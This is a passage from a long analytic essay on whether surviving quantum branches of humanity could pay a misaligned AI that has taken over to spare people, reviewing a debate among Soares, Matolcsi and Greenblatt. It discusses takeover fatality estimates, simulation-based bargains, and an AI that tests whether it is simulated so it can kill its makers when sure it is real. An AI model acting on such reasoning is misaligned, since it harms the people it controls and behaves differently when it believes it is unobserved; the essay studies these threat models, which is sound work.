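| Soares, over a long period | About 15%, as Greenblatt understood him | Below 1% if we fail | Human branches from the last 12,000 years |
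| Soares, for nearby branches | About 15%, as Greenblatt understood him | Below one in a billion if we fail | Branches close to ours |

These shares cover very different groups. Civilizations that seem as well prepared as ours can differ in history, institutions and even species, so they should vary much more than branches that divide today. Greenblatt's 30% could be right even if hardly any branches from the present succeed. Soares's figure of less than 1% since the end of the last ice age still allows a share far above one in a million. Only his guess about nearby branches clearly rules out payment for a year's delay.

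Even Greenblatt's optimistic numbers allow for some cases with no payers at all. An average 30% chance of avoiding takeover across the worst tenth of cases is compatible with a group in which every civilization fails. That group could make up as much as 5.6% of all cases without contradicting his overall takeover estimate of 35%, and it would then account for about one takeover in six.

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Greenblatt estimated that if misaligned AIs take over, about half of the people alive will die, and that there is a 25% chance of human extinction. These estimates average over easy and hard versions of alignment, and he didn't revise either of his earlier numbers. He thought it about 85% likely that the AIs would have at least a small motivation to keep people alive, whether from their own preferences or because someone else would compensate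 them. He didn't say how much of that 85% came from compensation by human branches.

A reader who replied to him gave that source only about 1%. The reader expected that if humanity is killed, its failure will have been "fairly overdetermined", leaving too few surviving branches to offer much.

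## Whether a nearly fixed outcome leaves any point in safety work

In the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi asked Soares why he works on reducing a risk that he suspects is already settled one way or the other. Matolcsi thought that if the outcome is overdetermined by a factor of 2<sup>75</sup>, Soares might do more good by earning money to buy malaria bed nets.

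Matolcsi and Greenblatt turned this question into an argument about q, the share of branches that succeed. People who work on AI safety presumably think their work makes a difference. Quantum noise affects how much of that work gets done, so it must also affect whether humanity survives in at least some branches. If the argument is sound, anyone who thinks safety work is worthwhile must accept a q far above 2<sup>−75</sup>.

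### From a career to a minimum branch share

The argument needs only a little arithmetic. Suppose a chance event happens in a share h of the branches, and that it raises the rate of success there by d. At least a fraction d of the branches with the event must then succeed, so

q ≥ h × d.

Matolcsi first applied this reasoning to Soares's birth. Quantum noise determined that Soares was conceived rather than a less able sibling. If 50 years of noise can change the chance of alignment by only 2<sup>−75</sup>, then Soares's life's work can't change it by much more than that. Soares replied that he finds the 75-bit limit much more plausible over years than over decades, which fits his concession that 75 quantum changes made 50 years ago would very likely be enough.

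Matolcsi didn't see why the date should matter so much. If the odds were one in a million 40 years ago and 2<sup>−75</sup> now, he asked, should he just plead with people over 40 to promise to pay?

This argument includes Greenblatt's assumption that Soares's existence lowers the risk by one in ten billion. He thought a much smaller effect would be somewhat surprising and might be a reason for Soares to do something else. He guessed that Soares was 35, and that a single quantum bit 35 years ago could decide whether someone as useful exists. If h is one half and d is 10<sup>−10</sup>, q from that date is at least 5 × 10<sup>−11</sup>, nearly two trillion times 2<sup>−75</sup>. One bit may be too few, because most of the children who could have been born instead would not have become AI safety researchers. Even if only one branch in 1,000 produced an equally useful person, the minimum for q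 would be about 10<sup>−13</sup>.

In his ten-year version, the benefit of one in ten trillion applies only to branches where Soares gets the extra week of work. Greenblatt allowed about ten quantum bits for arranging it. If only one branch in 1,024 gets that week, the minimum for all branches is about 10<sup>−16</sup>, still more than three million times 2<sup>−75</sup>.

Matolcsi's yearly version works in the opposite direction, from a tiny q to the value of the work. Over a year, some important people in the field will lose weeks to illness or other accidents. He estimated that a branch at the 90th percentile of luck gets the equivalent of 0.01 more years (about four days) of Soares's work than a typical branch. If q is 2<sup>−75</sup>, the luckiest tenth of branches can succeed at most ten times as often, or at a rate of about 2<sup>−72</sup>. Four days of work therefore add at most 2<sup>−72</sup>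 to the chance of success, and a full year adds at most 100 times as much, or about 2<sup>−65</sup>. Matolcsi gave a looser limit of 2<sup>−62</sup>, about one in five quintillion.

For someone who cares only about the eight billion people now alive, a one in five quintillion chance of saving everyone is worth about two billionths of a life, so bed nets are clearly better. But Matolcsi conceded that safety work could still be worth doing because the stakes are astronomical. To match the value of saving one life, the future would need to contain about 5 × 10<sup>18</sup> people, or about one for every 400 reachable stars. He thought preventing malaria would be better if Soares's figure were 2<sup>−100</sup> instead. Even then, about 80,000 people per star would make the two equal. A total utilitarian willing to act on such tiny probabilities could therefore accept Matolcsi's limit and keep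 working on AI safety.

The minimum shares are also too small to make the bargain work. At 5 × 10<sup>−11</sup>, survivors who gave up everything would offer an AI only 1/200 of what it loses from a year's delay, by Matolcsi's upper estimate of that loss. If the AI loses only one part in a trillion by sparing humanity, survivors could make up for it with 2% of their resources, but the ten-year minimum is too low even then. However, a researcher who thinks their own career reduces the risk by more than Greenblatt assumed gets a higher minimum. If their career lowers the risk by two in a million, and one bit decides whether they exist, the minimum reaches one in a million, the share at which survivors could make up for a year's delay with 1% of their resources.

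### Working on an outcome that is already fixed

Soares first replied by asking whether Matolcsi would give up on a fully deterministic universe just because its fate was fixed, when he didn't know whether it would live or die.

Mathematicians routinely work on problems whose answers are fixed but unknown to them. Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing about how to choose between research problems when we have little idea of the chances of success, asks how hard it is to prove or disprove the Goldbach conjecture, which holds that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. He asks the same about building a machine superintelligence. Whether the conjecture is true, and how long its shortest proof or disproof is, can't vary between branches, but someone who doesn't know the answers can still have a good reason to spend another year working on the conjecture.

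The same can be true of alignment even if the outcome doesn't depend on luck. Suppose alignment requires a fixed amount of research, somewhere between one year's worth and 1,000. Someone with no idea how much might spread their belief evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that one to ten years is as likely as ten to 100 or 100 to 1,000. If our civilization completes ten years' worth, they would give it a one in three chance of success. An eleventh year raises that chance by 1.4 percentage points, more than 100 million times the benefit Greenblatt assumed for Soares's entire career. Yet the result is the same in every branch, so if ours fails, no surviving branch exists to pay the AI to spare us.

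Matolcsi said that Soares hadn't answered his argument, and he had a point. The argument depends on noise actually making the amount of safety work differ between branches, not on determinism making effort useless.

Soares's second reply answers the question more directly. He said that his choices get their meaning from the worlds whose chances depend on them. He meant his very small shares for worlds where the Earth really is doomed, but he is motivated by the worlds where it "merely looks" that way.

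### Why the average says little about the losing cases

Ben Pace, another participant, suspected that the two sides were confusing the ratio between branches with a person's uncertainty about that ratio, and he seems to have been right. When researchers estimate how much their work lowers the risk, they average over everything they don't know about alignment. The inequality therefore sets a minimum for the average value of q, and that average is P, the person's credence in success. Someone who gives humanity a 20% chance already accepts an average of 20%, so they have little reason to object to a minimum of one in ten billion.

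But the bargain depends on q in the cases where humanity loses. Greenblatt called his argument "a bit messy" because he was averaging over logical facts. He wasn't sure how to fix it, but he still thought it was roughly right.

Two hypotheses show how large the gap can be. Under the first, alignment is feasible, and a researcher's life's work raises the share of successful branches by one in a million. Under the second, alignment is infeasible, only one branch in 2<sup>100</sup> succeeds, and the work makes no difference. The three people in the table all give humanity a 20% chance overall, but they differ on how likely alignment is to be feasible and on what share of branches succeed if it is.

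| Chance that alignment is within reach | Share that succeeds if it is | Average benefit of a life's work | Chance of almost no payers, after failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 25% | 8 in 10 million | 25% |
| 40% | 50% | 4 in 10 million | 75% |
| 20% | 99.9% | 2 in 10 million | More than 99.9% |

All three have good reason to do safety work. Even in the last row, it saves an expected 1,600 of the people now alive, and its average benefit is 2,000 times what Greenblatt assumed. But in that row, failure is so rare when alignment is within reach that anyone who sees failure should be almost certain that alignment was out of reach and that hardly anyone can pay.

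One might object that if 99.9% of branches succeed anyway, a safety researcher should work on something more urgent. A commenter made a similar objection to Soares, arguing that the work is probably wasted if alignment is nearly impossible. If alignment is easy, the commenter argued, most of the remaining danger comes from people destroying themselves in some other way, and Soares should work on preventing that.

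Safety work can be worthwhile even if it makes no difference when alignment is very easy or out of reach, provided there is a small chance of something in between. Suppose someone gives a 19.5% chance that alignment is so easy that practically every branch succeeds, a 79.5% chance that it is out of reach, and a 1% chance that half the branches succeed. If a life's work matters only in the last case, and raises the share of branches that succeed by one in a million, its average benefit is still one in 100 million, or 80 expected lives in a population of 8 billion. If our branch fails, the chance that half the branches succeeded is about 0.6%. In nearly all the remaining cases, too few branches succeeded to pay a misaligned AI to spare humanity.

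The argument is stronger against someone who thinks the outcome is finely balanced. In the earlier model of difficulty and luck, where our civilization usually completes ten years' worth of research, one more year has these effects:

- If alignment requires five years, the share that succeeds rises from 99.4% to 99.9%.
- If it requires ten, the share rises from 50% to 69%.
- If it requires 20, the share rises from one in 3.5 million to about one in 300,000.

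Extra work therefore helps most when many branches fail and many others survive that could pay to spare them. A researcher who values the work mainly because they think humanity is in this situation should also expect many branches to be able to pay if ours fails. Someone who thinks the work would have helped a lot even where alignment is very hard can't also believe that q is negligible there. Soares doesn't hold both views, since his reasons to act come from other worlds.

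### When many people decide alike

Another commenter suggested that Soares could accept Matolcsi's limit and still keep working. Perhaps the work of many people can change the outcome even if one life's work can't, so someone might work on alignment for the same reasons that people vote.

In *'Rationality' of voting in elections*, Yudkowsky describes a regional election that one candidate won by 50,833 votes to 50,220. Causal decision theory judges an act by what it physically changes, and one more vote would almost certainly have changed nothing. Logical decision theory treats a person's choice as the result of reasoning that other people share, so a voter should weigh what would be gained and lost if everyone who reasons the same way voted.

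*Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* reaches a similar conclusion through evidential decision theory, which recommends the act that would be the best news about the world. Your voting is some evidence that people like you are voting too. Even a weak correlation can be enough to justify acting if the shared benefit is large. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma that the philosopher David Lewis discussed, two people can each take $1,000, and each receives $1 million if the other leaves the $1,000. On the evidential view, both should leave it if the chance that they choose alike is above 50.05%.

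This reply avoids Matolcsi's limit because noise rarely changes many people's decisions at once. Suppose that 10,000 researchers all find the same argument for safety work convincing, and that alignment succeeds only if at least 5,000 of them do the work. Illness and accidents remove a few hundred in each branch, but never close to half. No single absence changes the outcome, so someone comparing branches would conclude that each career is worthless. But if the argument had persuaded none of them, every branch would have failed.

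It is unclear how far this reasoning applies to actual researchers. Yudkowsky notes that nobody has settled how similar two people's reasoning must be for their decisions to count together, and that voting may still be irrational if the group of similar reasoners is small or the election isn't close. He also doubts that evidential decision theory gives much reason to vote, because people have already seen how many others like them voted. AI safety researchers likewise know that many of their colleagues have chosen this work.

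Matolcsi had anticipated this kind of reply. He asked why humanity can't make an insurance contract with people in worlds where safety work could change the outcome, if Soares works because his decisions are correlated with theirs. That correlation is reason enough to do safety work, because it means people will do the work where it can help. But an insurance contract also needs survivors to pay. Correlation would make survivors in those worlds willing to pay, but it wouldn't create survivors in branches where alignment couldn't be achieved.

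## Which surviving branches could pay for ours

If nearly every branch that separates from ours today fails along with us, only branches that separated earlier could pay for ours. People there had more time to become wiser or luckier than us, so more of them may have survived. But they have less in common with us and less reason to pay for us.

In the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Soares described a trade-off in how far back to look for branches that could pay for ours. People who separated from us shortly before the disaster would badly want to help, but nearly all of them die when we do. If we instead count all evolved life, some of it presumably survives, but it has "rather a lot of fools to pay for". Moving the split back in time adds survivors, but also adds failed civilizations that need their help. Soares guessed that one would have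 to go back at least a generation, and then hope that changes in the weather had produced a population unusually good at handling AI.

The table uses invented numbers to show how the available payment depends on survival and generosity. If a share q of the branches survives, there are q/(1 − q) surviving branches for every failed one, by measure. If survivors give away a fraction f of their resources, the payment available for each failed branch is fq/(1 − q). The last column compares that payment with 10<sup>−8</sup>, Matolcsi's upper estimate of what an AI loses from a year's delay.

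| When the branches split | Share that succeeds | Fraction the survivors give | Payment compared with the AI's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year ago | 10<sup>−12</sup> | 10% | 1/100,000 |
| 35 years ago | 10<sup>−5</sup> | 1% | 10 times |
| 200 years ago | 10<sup>−3</sup> | One in a million | 1/10 |

In this example, only the people who split from us 35 years ago can offer the AI enough. Survivors who split from us more recently are too rare, even though they would be generous, and those who split earlier wouldn't be generous enough despite being common. With other numbers, the best split date would change, or no date would work. The argument needs only one group that can offer enough, because an AI can accept an offer from any of them.

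### Why the number of failed civilizations cancels out

Matolcsi argued that the number of failed civilizations to rescue doesn't matter by itself, because the survivors have many branches too and "the only thing that matters is the ratio" of saved worlds to failed ones.

If 1% of the measure survives and pays 1% of its resources, and the other 99% consists of 99 failed civilizations of equal measure, each AI receives about 10,000 times what it loses from a year's delay. If the same 99% is instead divided equally among 99 million civilizations, each AI's share of the payment is a million times smaller, but so is the measure of the branches in which it gives something up, so the payment is still about 10,000 times the loss.

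The survivors can draw lots instead of dividing their payment into tiny pieces. In an example Soares gave while setting out the case against his own view, one branch in a billion resembles dath ilan, the well-coordinated fictional Earth, and nearly all of those branches survive while nearly all the others fail. The survivors toss 30 quantum coins, which have about a billion possible results, and assign one failed civilization to each result. They spend a millionth of their resources on the civilization they draw. Every result occurs in some branch, so each failed civilization gets help from about a billionth of the survivors' measure.

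Soares estimated that this would provide each failed civilization with a quintillionth of a universe. The correct figure is about a quadrillionth, since there is one survivor for every billion failures and each survivor pays a millionth. With 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> stars in reach, that is about two million stars. The lottery makes this payment easier to deliver but does not increase it. Two million stars would be plenty for a simulated Earth, but by Matolcsi's upper estimate, they are ten million times too few to make up for a year's delay.

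A lottery also addresses one commenter's worry that misaligned AIs might have 2<sup>100</sup> different goals, far too many for anyone to pay one by one. Matolcsi suggested that the survivors "spin a big quantum wheel" and trade with whichever AI comes up.

### Who counts as the same people

How far back the split can go depends partly on which people the survivors regard as versions of themselves. Soares had written about branches that separate at the "last minute", which Matolcsi took to mean the last 60 seconds. Matolcsi objected that, two years from now, most branches that start today will contain someone with his "memories and ID card". He argued that this person will be him by most definitions, and will want to save his other versions. Soares replied that he had meant whatever timescale Matolcsi considered relevant.

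Greenblatt pointed out that how long ago a branch can have split from ours and still count depends on the standard used. Someone who cares about genetic copies can count any branch that split after their birth. Someone who cares about shared experiences might count only those that split after they were about 16. For most adults, even that cutoff is more than a decade ago.

He was willing to go back further, to branches that split from ours 35 years ago. Many people now over 50 would be alive in both branches, and he expected them to care about their other selves and those selves' children. He guessed that they would care less than about a branch that had just split off, but by less than a factor of ten. If they paid a tenth as much, the smallest workable share of surviving branches would rise about tenfold. Going back 35 years would be worthwhile if it made surviving branches more than ten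 times as common, which seems likely given how many different people could have been born in that time.

Soares thought that people draw the line much more narrowly. He had watched a friend toss a quantum coin for a treat, lose, and mourn that a different person would get to eat it, even though the two versions of the friend had separated only moments before. But the friend's reaction is weak evidence about whether people would give up resources to save a life. Parents don't get to taste the food their children eat either, and most would still give up a great deal to keep their children alive.

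The same question arises about the people being rescued. Soares conceded that it is easier to argue for the rescue of someone who has your genes and childhood but whose life diverged from yours years ago, but he didn't think it honest to tell you that you would therefore survive. Matolcsi would give an AI ten planets for leaving people on Earth alone, but at most two if it killed everyone and ran copies of their minds on a computer. He would give those two only if he were assured that the copies had experiences like those of the originals.

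Matolcsi and Soares also disagreed about whether people in a failed branch can take any credit for their own rescue. Matolcsi argued that our decision to pay if we win is correlated with the decisions of our luckier counterparts, so our decision is part of what saves us. Soares compared this to a child who watches a firefighter at work and claims part of the credit because the child would do the same if strong enough. Matolcsi accepted the comparison for rescuers from dath ilan but not for genetic copies of people alive today, whose decisions should resemble ours much more closely.

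An AI has to predict whether the survivors will pay, so evidence matters more to the bargain than credit does. What people here say they would do is a much better guide to their near-duplicates than to strangers. If the payers separated from us long ago, the AI has to rely on more general facts about people.

### Starting from 200 years ago

Matolcsi thinks those general facts are enough, so he is willing to count from 200 years ago. The people in the successful civilization don't need our names or memories, as long as somebody there is likely to have the same idea.

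He doesn't think this condition is demanding. Several people have already come up with versions of the plan, which requires only that, before alignment succeeded, some people were unsure whether it would. That would probably be true of almost any human civilization building its first powerful AI, including one that split from ours in 1826.

This makes it plausible that distant survivors would think of the plan, but they might not fund it for people like us. Matolcsi's motive is to save his friends and their children, but none of them were ever born in a branch that split from ours in 1826. The survivors there would have their own friends in failed branches much closer to theirs, and might pay only for those branches. An AI in our branch could expect a payment only if the survivors also covered worlds whose last two centuries were quite different from their own. They might do so out of general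 concern for other people, or because they would have wanted the same protection before they knew they would succeed.

One commenter asked, in effect, why anyone should go back only 200 years. Suppose that in the Triassic, more than 200 million years ago, the relatives of crocodiles had a 20% chance of eventually producing an intelligent species that aligned its AI. Humans might appear in only 5% of the branches from that time and align their AI in only 0.01% of all those branches. The crocodiles' successors would then control 2,000 times as much measure as our successors, so an AI looking for rich trading partners might do better to find out what the crocodiles' successors want.

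Matolcsi replied that the descendants of crows would have little reason to want humans left alive. He didn't expect them to care much about other animals just because they were related, as people don't care much more about baboons than about hippos. But humanity's survivors would include people who remembered being afraid that AI would kill their families. People from a branch that split from ours in 1826 would fall between these cases, because they would remember the same kind of fear, but for different families.

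### Telling real failures from imaginary ones

Soares also objected that distant payers would be almost useless even if they were numerous and generous. To draw a failed civilization by lot, they would first need a list of them. They can't observe other branches, so they would have to work out which civilizations arose there and failed. He argued that their list would consist almost entirely of civilizations that could plausibly have existed but have practically no measure.

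He compared the civilizations that have real measure to thin, wiggly curves etched all over a disk. It is easy to pick a random point on the disk and draw a plausible curve through it, but much harder to pick only points that lie on the real curves.

Soares's other analogy was a box of gas. Someone compresses the gas into one corner, then releases it and lets it bounce around for 13 billion years. If you know the size of the box and measure the pressure and temperature, you can easily describe an arrangement of molecules that fits. But hardly any such arrangement would return to the corner if you ran the motion backward, and only those that would are possible results of what really happened. Starting your simulation from a plausible arrangement ten minutes earlier hardly helps, because you have the same problem choosing that one. You would have to start from nearly the beginning, which for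 civilizations, Soares thought, would mean the Big Bang.

The leftover uncertainty can be measured in bits. If the survivors can't distinguish a real civilization from 1,023 equally plausible imaginary ones, they have ten bits left, and only 1/1,024 of their payment reaches the real one. With b leftover bits, the payment available for each failed branch becomes

f × q/(1 − q) × 2<sup>−b</sup>.

Each additional leftover bit halves the expected payment. Suppose again that the survivors pay 1% and the AI loses 10<sup>−8</sup> through delay. With no leftover bits, one branch in a million has to succeed for the payment to cover the loss. With ten bits, about one in 1,000 has to succeed, and with 20 bits, about half. With 50 bits, the surviving branches would have to outnumber the failed ones by a billion to one.

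Soares's best guess was that a distant branch of humanity would still have at least 50 bits of uncertainty left after spending the resources of whole stars on the problem. If one such branch in a billion survived and gave up its entire universe, the payment for each failed civilization would be about 1/500 of a star. He thought even 50 bits was generous, and that a mature superintelligence could easily be left with 1,000, which would reduce the payment to practically nothing. He said he was very uncertain about all of this.

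Another commenter thought the mistakes might cancel out. If you try to bring back a dead person by using quantum coin flips to write a computer file at random, you will almost certainly create somebody else. But if people in enough other branches try the same thing, one of them will create the person you wanted, and you will have created someone another branch wanted. This works if every plausible person is somebody whom another branch has lost. Soares argued that most plausible civilizations have almost no measure anywhere, so help sent to them would be wasted.

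### The argument over two AIs

Matolcsi didn't see how this objection applied to his simulations. He imagined a universe containing only two AIs. One wants paperclips and lives in the real world. The other wants corkscrews and lives in a very different world that aliens are simulating. God tells both that one of them is simulated, and that the simulated AI will get ten real planets if it gives up one of its own. The real AI would get nothing for giving one up. Neither can tell which one it is. Matolcsi expected both to give up a planet, although the aliens had never simulated anything like the real AI.

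Soares answered that the example depended on God telling the AIs that there were only two of them. Without that information, an AI would have to consider how many AIs the simulators could have chosen. If the simulators have N bits of uncertainty, there are about 2<sup>N</sup> candidates, and the chance that they picked this one is about 2<sup>−N</sup>. The AI should therefore be almost certain that it is real unless the simulators run an exponentially large number of simulations, and they wouldn't have enough resources to give away ten planets in each.

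Matolcsi replied that the details of the AI's world are just as surprising if that world is real. Suppose evolved life aligns its AI in half of all branches, and each successful civilization runs two simulations in which an AI takes over. A new AI that knows only this should put the chance that it is simulated at two in three. It then learns that gravity is 9.8 meters per second squared, that its makers have two eyes, and that one of them is called Sam Altman. It couldn't have predicted these facts whether its world was real or simulated, so learning them shouldn't change the odds.

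A third participant defended Soares using a Solomonoff inductor, an ideal reasoner that considers every computer program that could have produced its observations and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. The participant argued that it takes more bits to describe a simulation than a real planet. A program that describes a real planet has to specify a branch and a place within it, while one that describes a simulation has to specify a branch that contains simulators and then find the right simulation inside it. Matolcsi thought the two descriptions would be about equally long, since one has to locate the Earth and the other has to locate a server. Soares said this would be true if the simulators had only one simulation to run, but they have 2<sup>N</sup> to choose from.

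Neither convinced the other, so Matolcsi offered to bet $100 on the verdict of one or three judges they both trusted. Soares accepted in principle, and they moved to a private document to agree on the exact question the judges would decide.

### Why Soares gave up the objection

The judges never had to rule, because Matolcsi changed Soares's mind while they were still drafting the terms. Soares said publicly that his argument about real and imaginary civilizations had been "straightforwardly incorrect".

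One reason is that a simulated civilization has the same measure as the branch containing the computer that runs it. That measure is substantial, even if the simulators are extremely unsure which civilizations arose elsewhere and have to imagine one. The simulated civilization's AI is then as real, in the sense that matters here, as one that took over a natural planet. Soares had treated the simulators' ignorance as if it gave their simulations almost no measure.

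The other reason is that the trade can work even if the simulators never guess a real civilization correctly. In the earlier example of five branches, four fail and one succeeds. Suppose the survivors in the fifth simulate a civilization that never existed, and give its AI ten planets if it spares its makers. If neither the four real AIs in the failed branches nor the simulated one can tell whether they are simulated, the same reasoning will lead them all to the same choice. If they spare their makers, the real AIs give up four planets in total and the simulated one gains ten. The simulated civilization doesn't need to have the right history or people, or even a planet that resembles the Earth.

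The survivors still have to get the AIs' goals roughly right. Soares accepted the argument provided that an AI can't predict any difference between the values of real and simulated AIs. If the survivors simulated only corkscrew makers, a paperclip maximizer could infer from its own goals that it was real. But estimating how often AIs want paperclips is far easier than reconstructing the history of every civilization that built such an AI.

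Soares also accepted that survivors might avoid guessing by finding a real alien species about to build a misaligned AI and using it as their sample. He still believed the arrangement amounts to a sale to nearby aliens.

His concession removes the factor of 2<sup>−b</sup> from the payment, which leaves the ratio of surviving to failed measure as the main limit. It doesn't help someone who wants to recreate particular dead people, because the wrong history would produce different people. By contrast, the AI in a failed branch can spare its makers without the survivors ever learning who they were.

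### An AI that can tell it is real

Later in the thread, the participant who had brought up the Solomonoff inductor objected that Soares had conceded too much. If most of the histories the simulators consider plausible never occur naturally in any branch, then most of their simulations must differ from physical reality. A reasoner with unlimited computing power could work out which histories the laws of physics produce. If it found itself in one of those histories, and no simulators anywhere had happened to simulate exactly that one, it would correctly conclude that it was real.

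Such an AI would have no reason to spare anyone. Even if it cared about paperclips in every branch, it could kill its makers without reducing the survivors' payments, which would depend on what the simulated AIs did. The five AIs in the example cooperate only because they can't choose to spare people in simulations and kill them in reality.

The participant acknowledged that the objection relies on an ideal reasoner. A real AI can't compute the history of the universe, and may not be able to tell a very good simulation from a perfect one. The participant was also unsure whether a limited reasoner's inability to tell them apart should count the same as the evidence really being identical.

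Soares agreed that even a superintelligence would probably struggle to fool another one about this in practice. The simulators might have to interfere constantly with the AI's attempts to check its own reasoning, which would strain the trade and come close to a threat. He thought that if they couldn't fool it, their purchasing power would fall dramatically, except when they dealt with real aliens nearby. He considered the point mostly moot because they could still deal with those aliens.

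For payers in other branches, though, it makes the timing of the AI's decision crucial. An AI that commits early, as Matolcsi asks, probably can't tell whether it is in a simulation, but if it waits until it understands physics and history much better, it may find a difference from reality that the simulators missed.

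## Choosing AI strategy by quantum coin

Nearly every branch that starts today could fail because the people in each would weigh the same evidence, settle on the same plan for AI and find out too late that it doesn't work. A government could avoid this by letting a quantum measurement choose between two plans. For example, it could send a photon at a half-silvered mirror and follow one plan if the photon goes through and the other if it bounces off. Each plan would then be followed in half of the branches, by measure. If either plan works, the survivors in its branches can pay misaligned AIs in other branches to spare the people there.

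### Splitting the timeline

*Splitting the timeline as an extinction risk intervention* (Sempere, 2022) proposes using quantum events to divide history into parts whose fates are independent. This proposal set off the online argument about painted houses and bouncing particles. Suppose humanity has a 50% chance of extinction. If every branch shares the same fate, there is a 50% chance that nobody survives anywhere. If history is split into two halves with independent fates, the chance that humanity dies out in both is 25%, so the chance that it survives in at least one is 75%. With ten independent parts, that chance is 99.9%. People in any one part still have a 50% chance of survival.

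It is hard to create branches whose risks are independent. Choosing the color of a house by quantum measurement splits the timeline, but the same AI, asteroid or pandemic threatens both branches. Sempere therefore wanted to randomize large decisions, such as whether the foundation Open Philanthropy should put more money into OpenAI. Another suggestion was to feed quantum randomness into widely used services, such as random-number websites and cryptocurrency contracts, in the hope that many small differences would add up. Sempere guessed that this could cost less than $10 million and might protect against dangers nobody has thought of yet.

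A surviving branch does not by itself help people in the others. A May 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, drawing on the debate over Matolcsi's essay, asked whether civilizations should choose their strategies at random if a few survivors could rescue the rest, and argued that this "reduces logical risk". A logical risk is a danger that depends on a fixed fact and so strikes every branch or none. *Six AI Risk/Strategy Ideas* used the term in 2019, and its examples include the possibility that AI safety requires extremely difficult global coordination. If coordination is fairly easy and we fail at it through some accident of our own history, the 2019 post counts that as a physical risk, because other branches may do better.

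The 2025 post also suggested that someone generate a random number on a prearranged date. If it fell above the 95th percentile, everyone would adopt the most pessimistic strategy, that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), with less arguing and more urgency. Readers reluctant to accept a 5% chance of this could use the 99th percentile instead. Since 2024, MIRI has aimed to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, and it believes nothing less will prevent disaster.

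### Sending one branch in 1,024 the other way

Under strategy A, companies keep building more capable AI while researchers work on alignment. Under strategy B, governments stop frontier development everywhere. Suppose that exactly one of these works, that a logical fact determines which, and that A has a 60% chance of working given the evidence. These assumptions are much simpler than reality, but they make the effect of the coin easy to see.

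Decision-makers who pick the strategy more likely to succeed will follow A in every branch. There is then a 60% chance that every branch succeeds and a 40% chance that every branch fails, in which case no surviving branch could pay a misaligned AI to spare humanity.

Now suppose they toss ten quantum coins and follow B only if all ten land heads, which happens in one branch in 1,024. If A is right, 99.9% of branches succeed. If B is right, about 0.1% do. The expected share of success is

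0.6 × 1,023/1,024 + 0.4 × 1/1,024 ≈ 59.98%.

So the coins lower the average by about a fiftieth of a percentage point, and there are paying branches whichever strategy is right.

A share of 1/1,024 is nearly 1,000 times the one-in-a-million threshold for a 1% payment, so the survivors would need to pay only one part in 98,000 of what they own. That is still about 100 times Matolcsi's budget of one part in ten million, which requires a share of about 9%. Three coins would be enough, because they would send one branch in eight (12.5%) to B.

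More generally, if A has probability p of being right and a share s of the branches follows B, the expected share of branches that succeed is p − (2p − 1)s. The table uses p = 60% and a loss to the AI of 10<sup>−8</sup> from a year's delay.

| Branches that follow B | Expected share that succeeds | Payment needed if B is right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | Nobody survives to pay |
| 1 in 8 (three coins) | 57.5% | One part in 14 million |
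| 1 in 20 (95th percentile) | 59% | One part in 5 million |
| 1 in 100 (99th percentile) | 59.8% | One part in a million |
| 1 in 1,024 (ten coins) | 59.98% | One part in 98,000 |
| 1 in 1,048,576 (twenty coins) | 59.99998% | 1% |

A commenter on *quantum versus logical bombs* had proposed letting a quantum generator decide whether to pay Armstrong's five euros for the quantum trigger, so that only 1% of branches pay. The average price would be five cents, and about 0.1% of the measure would survive if the digit of pi turned out badly.

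The coins also make the offer depend less on the AI not knowing how hard alignment was. An AI that works out that B was the right strategy can learn from a public record of the procedure that one branch in 1,024 was set to follow it.

### Why the digits of pi won't do

Suppose the decision-makers instead read ten distant binary digits of pi and follow B only if all ten are ones. Nobody knows the digits in advance, so the expected share of branches that succeed is again 59.98%. But every branch that uses the same ten digits gets the same result, so they all follow A or all follow B. The chance that no branch succeeds is 40.02%, slightly higher than if the decision-makers had ignored the digits and chosen A, and randomizing this way produces no paying branches to make up for the difference.

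A printed table of random numbers has the same defect, as does random-number software whose seed someone has already entered. An ordinary coin toss may be little better. The randomness has to come from a quantum event after people commit to the plan.

### Two million-bit numbers

One commenter thought Sempere's proposal was confused from the start, arguing that an event in a quantum world is either sensitive to quantum noise or practically determined. If extinction is sensitive to noise, some branches avoid it anyway. If it is determined, its probability is 0 or 1, and there is no 50% to raise to 75%. Sempere replied that the 50% could describe a person's ignorance of an outcome that is already fixed.

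The commenter then built an example in which that reply works. A quantum coin picks one of two fixed numbers, each a million bits long, such as the opening digits of pi and of *e*. Humanity is destroyed if the chosen number is a product of exactly two primes, and nobody knows whether either number is. The commenter agreed that, in a world with no other branching, tossing the coin gives a better chance that some branch survives than using the first number in every branch.

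Roughly one million-bit number in 50,000 is a product of exactly two primes. If all branches depend on the first number, there is a 1 in 50,000 chance that all of them end. With the coin, they all end only if both numbers are such products, which has a chance of about one in 2.5 billion, but the chance that half of them end is about 1 in 25,000. The average loss is the same with or without the coin.

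Splitting helps here because the two sides of the coin depend on different unknown facts. If both sides had used the first number, the coin would have changed nothing. Similarly, a coin that chooses between two AI companies is useless if both will train their systems by the same method and that method doesn't work. Strategies A and B are the ideal case, since each works exactly when the other fails.

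The commenter added that the real world differs from the example because quantum noise probably leaves most outcomes open over a long enough period. The most serious doubt about the proposal is whether this noise already produces different outcomes in different branches, which would make the coin unnecessary.

### Whether noise has already tossed the coin

Another commenter thought deliberate splitting was astronomically unlikely to make the difference between no surviving branches and at least one. There are so many branches that some probably survive anyway, and each two-way split can at most double their number. Sempere first replied that quantum effects rarely influence large events, so the branches remain closely correlated. As an example of quantum luck preventing an AI catastrophe, Sempere imagined the first researchers who worked out how to build the AI dying of aneurysms, one after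 another, until the world noticed and banned the research. Sempere later wrote "No longer as excited" at the top of the post, citing the commenter's objection and the point that molecular noise changes which children are born.

The objection is decisive if the aim is only for someone to survive somewhere, but the bargain needs survivors in a minimum share of branches. If noise alone leads one branch in 1,000 to choose strategy B, flipping ten quantum coins only doubles that share. If noise leads one in a trillion to choose it, the coins increase the share about a billionfold, from far below the one-in-a-million threshold to far above it.

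It is hard to say which is closer to the truth. One participant argued that anyone who seriously considers tossing a coin between two options must be undecided, so there should be fairly ordinary branches in which they choose the other one. Sempere thought this becomes less likely as the decision approaches. The participant is probably right about choices made by a few people who are nearly evenly divided, like OpenAI's board in 2023. But a large government that commissions careful studies, finds that A has a 60% chance and follows the evidence may well choose A in almost every branch. Careful decisions vary less between branches because good procedures filter out noise.

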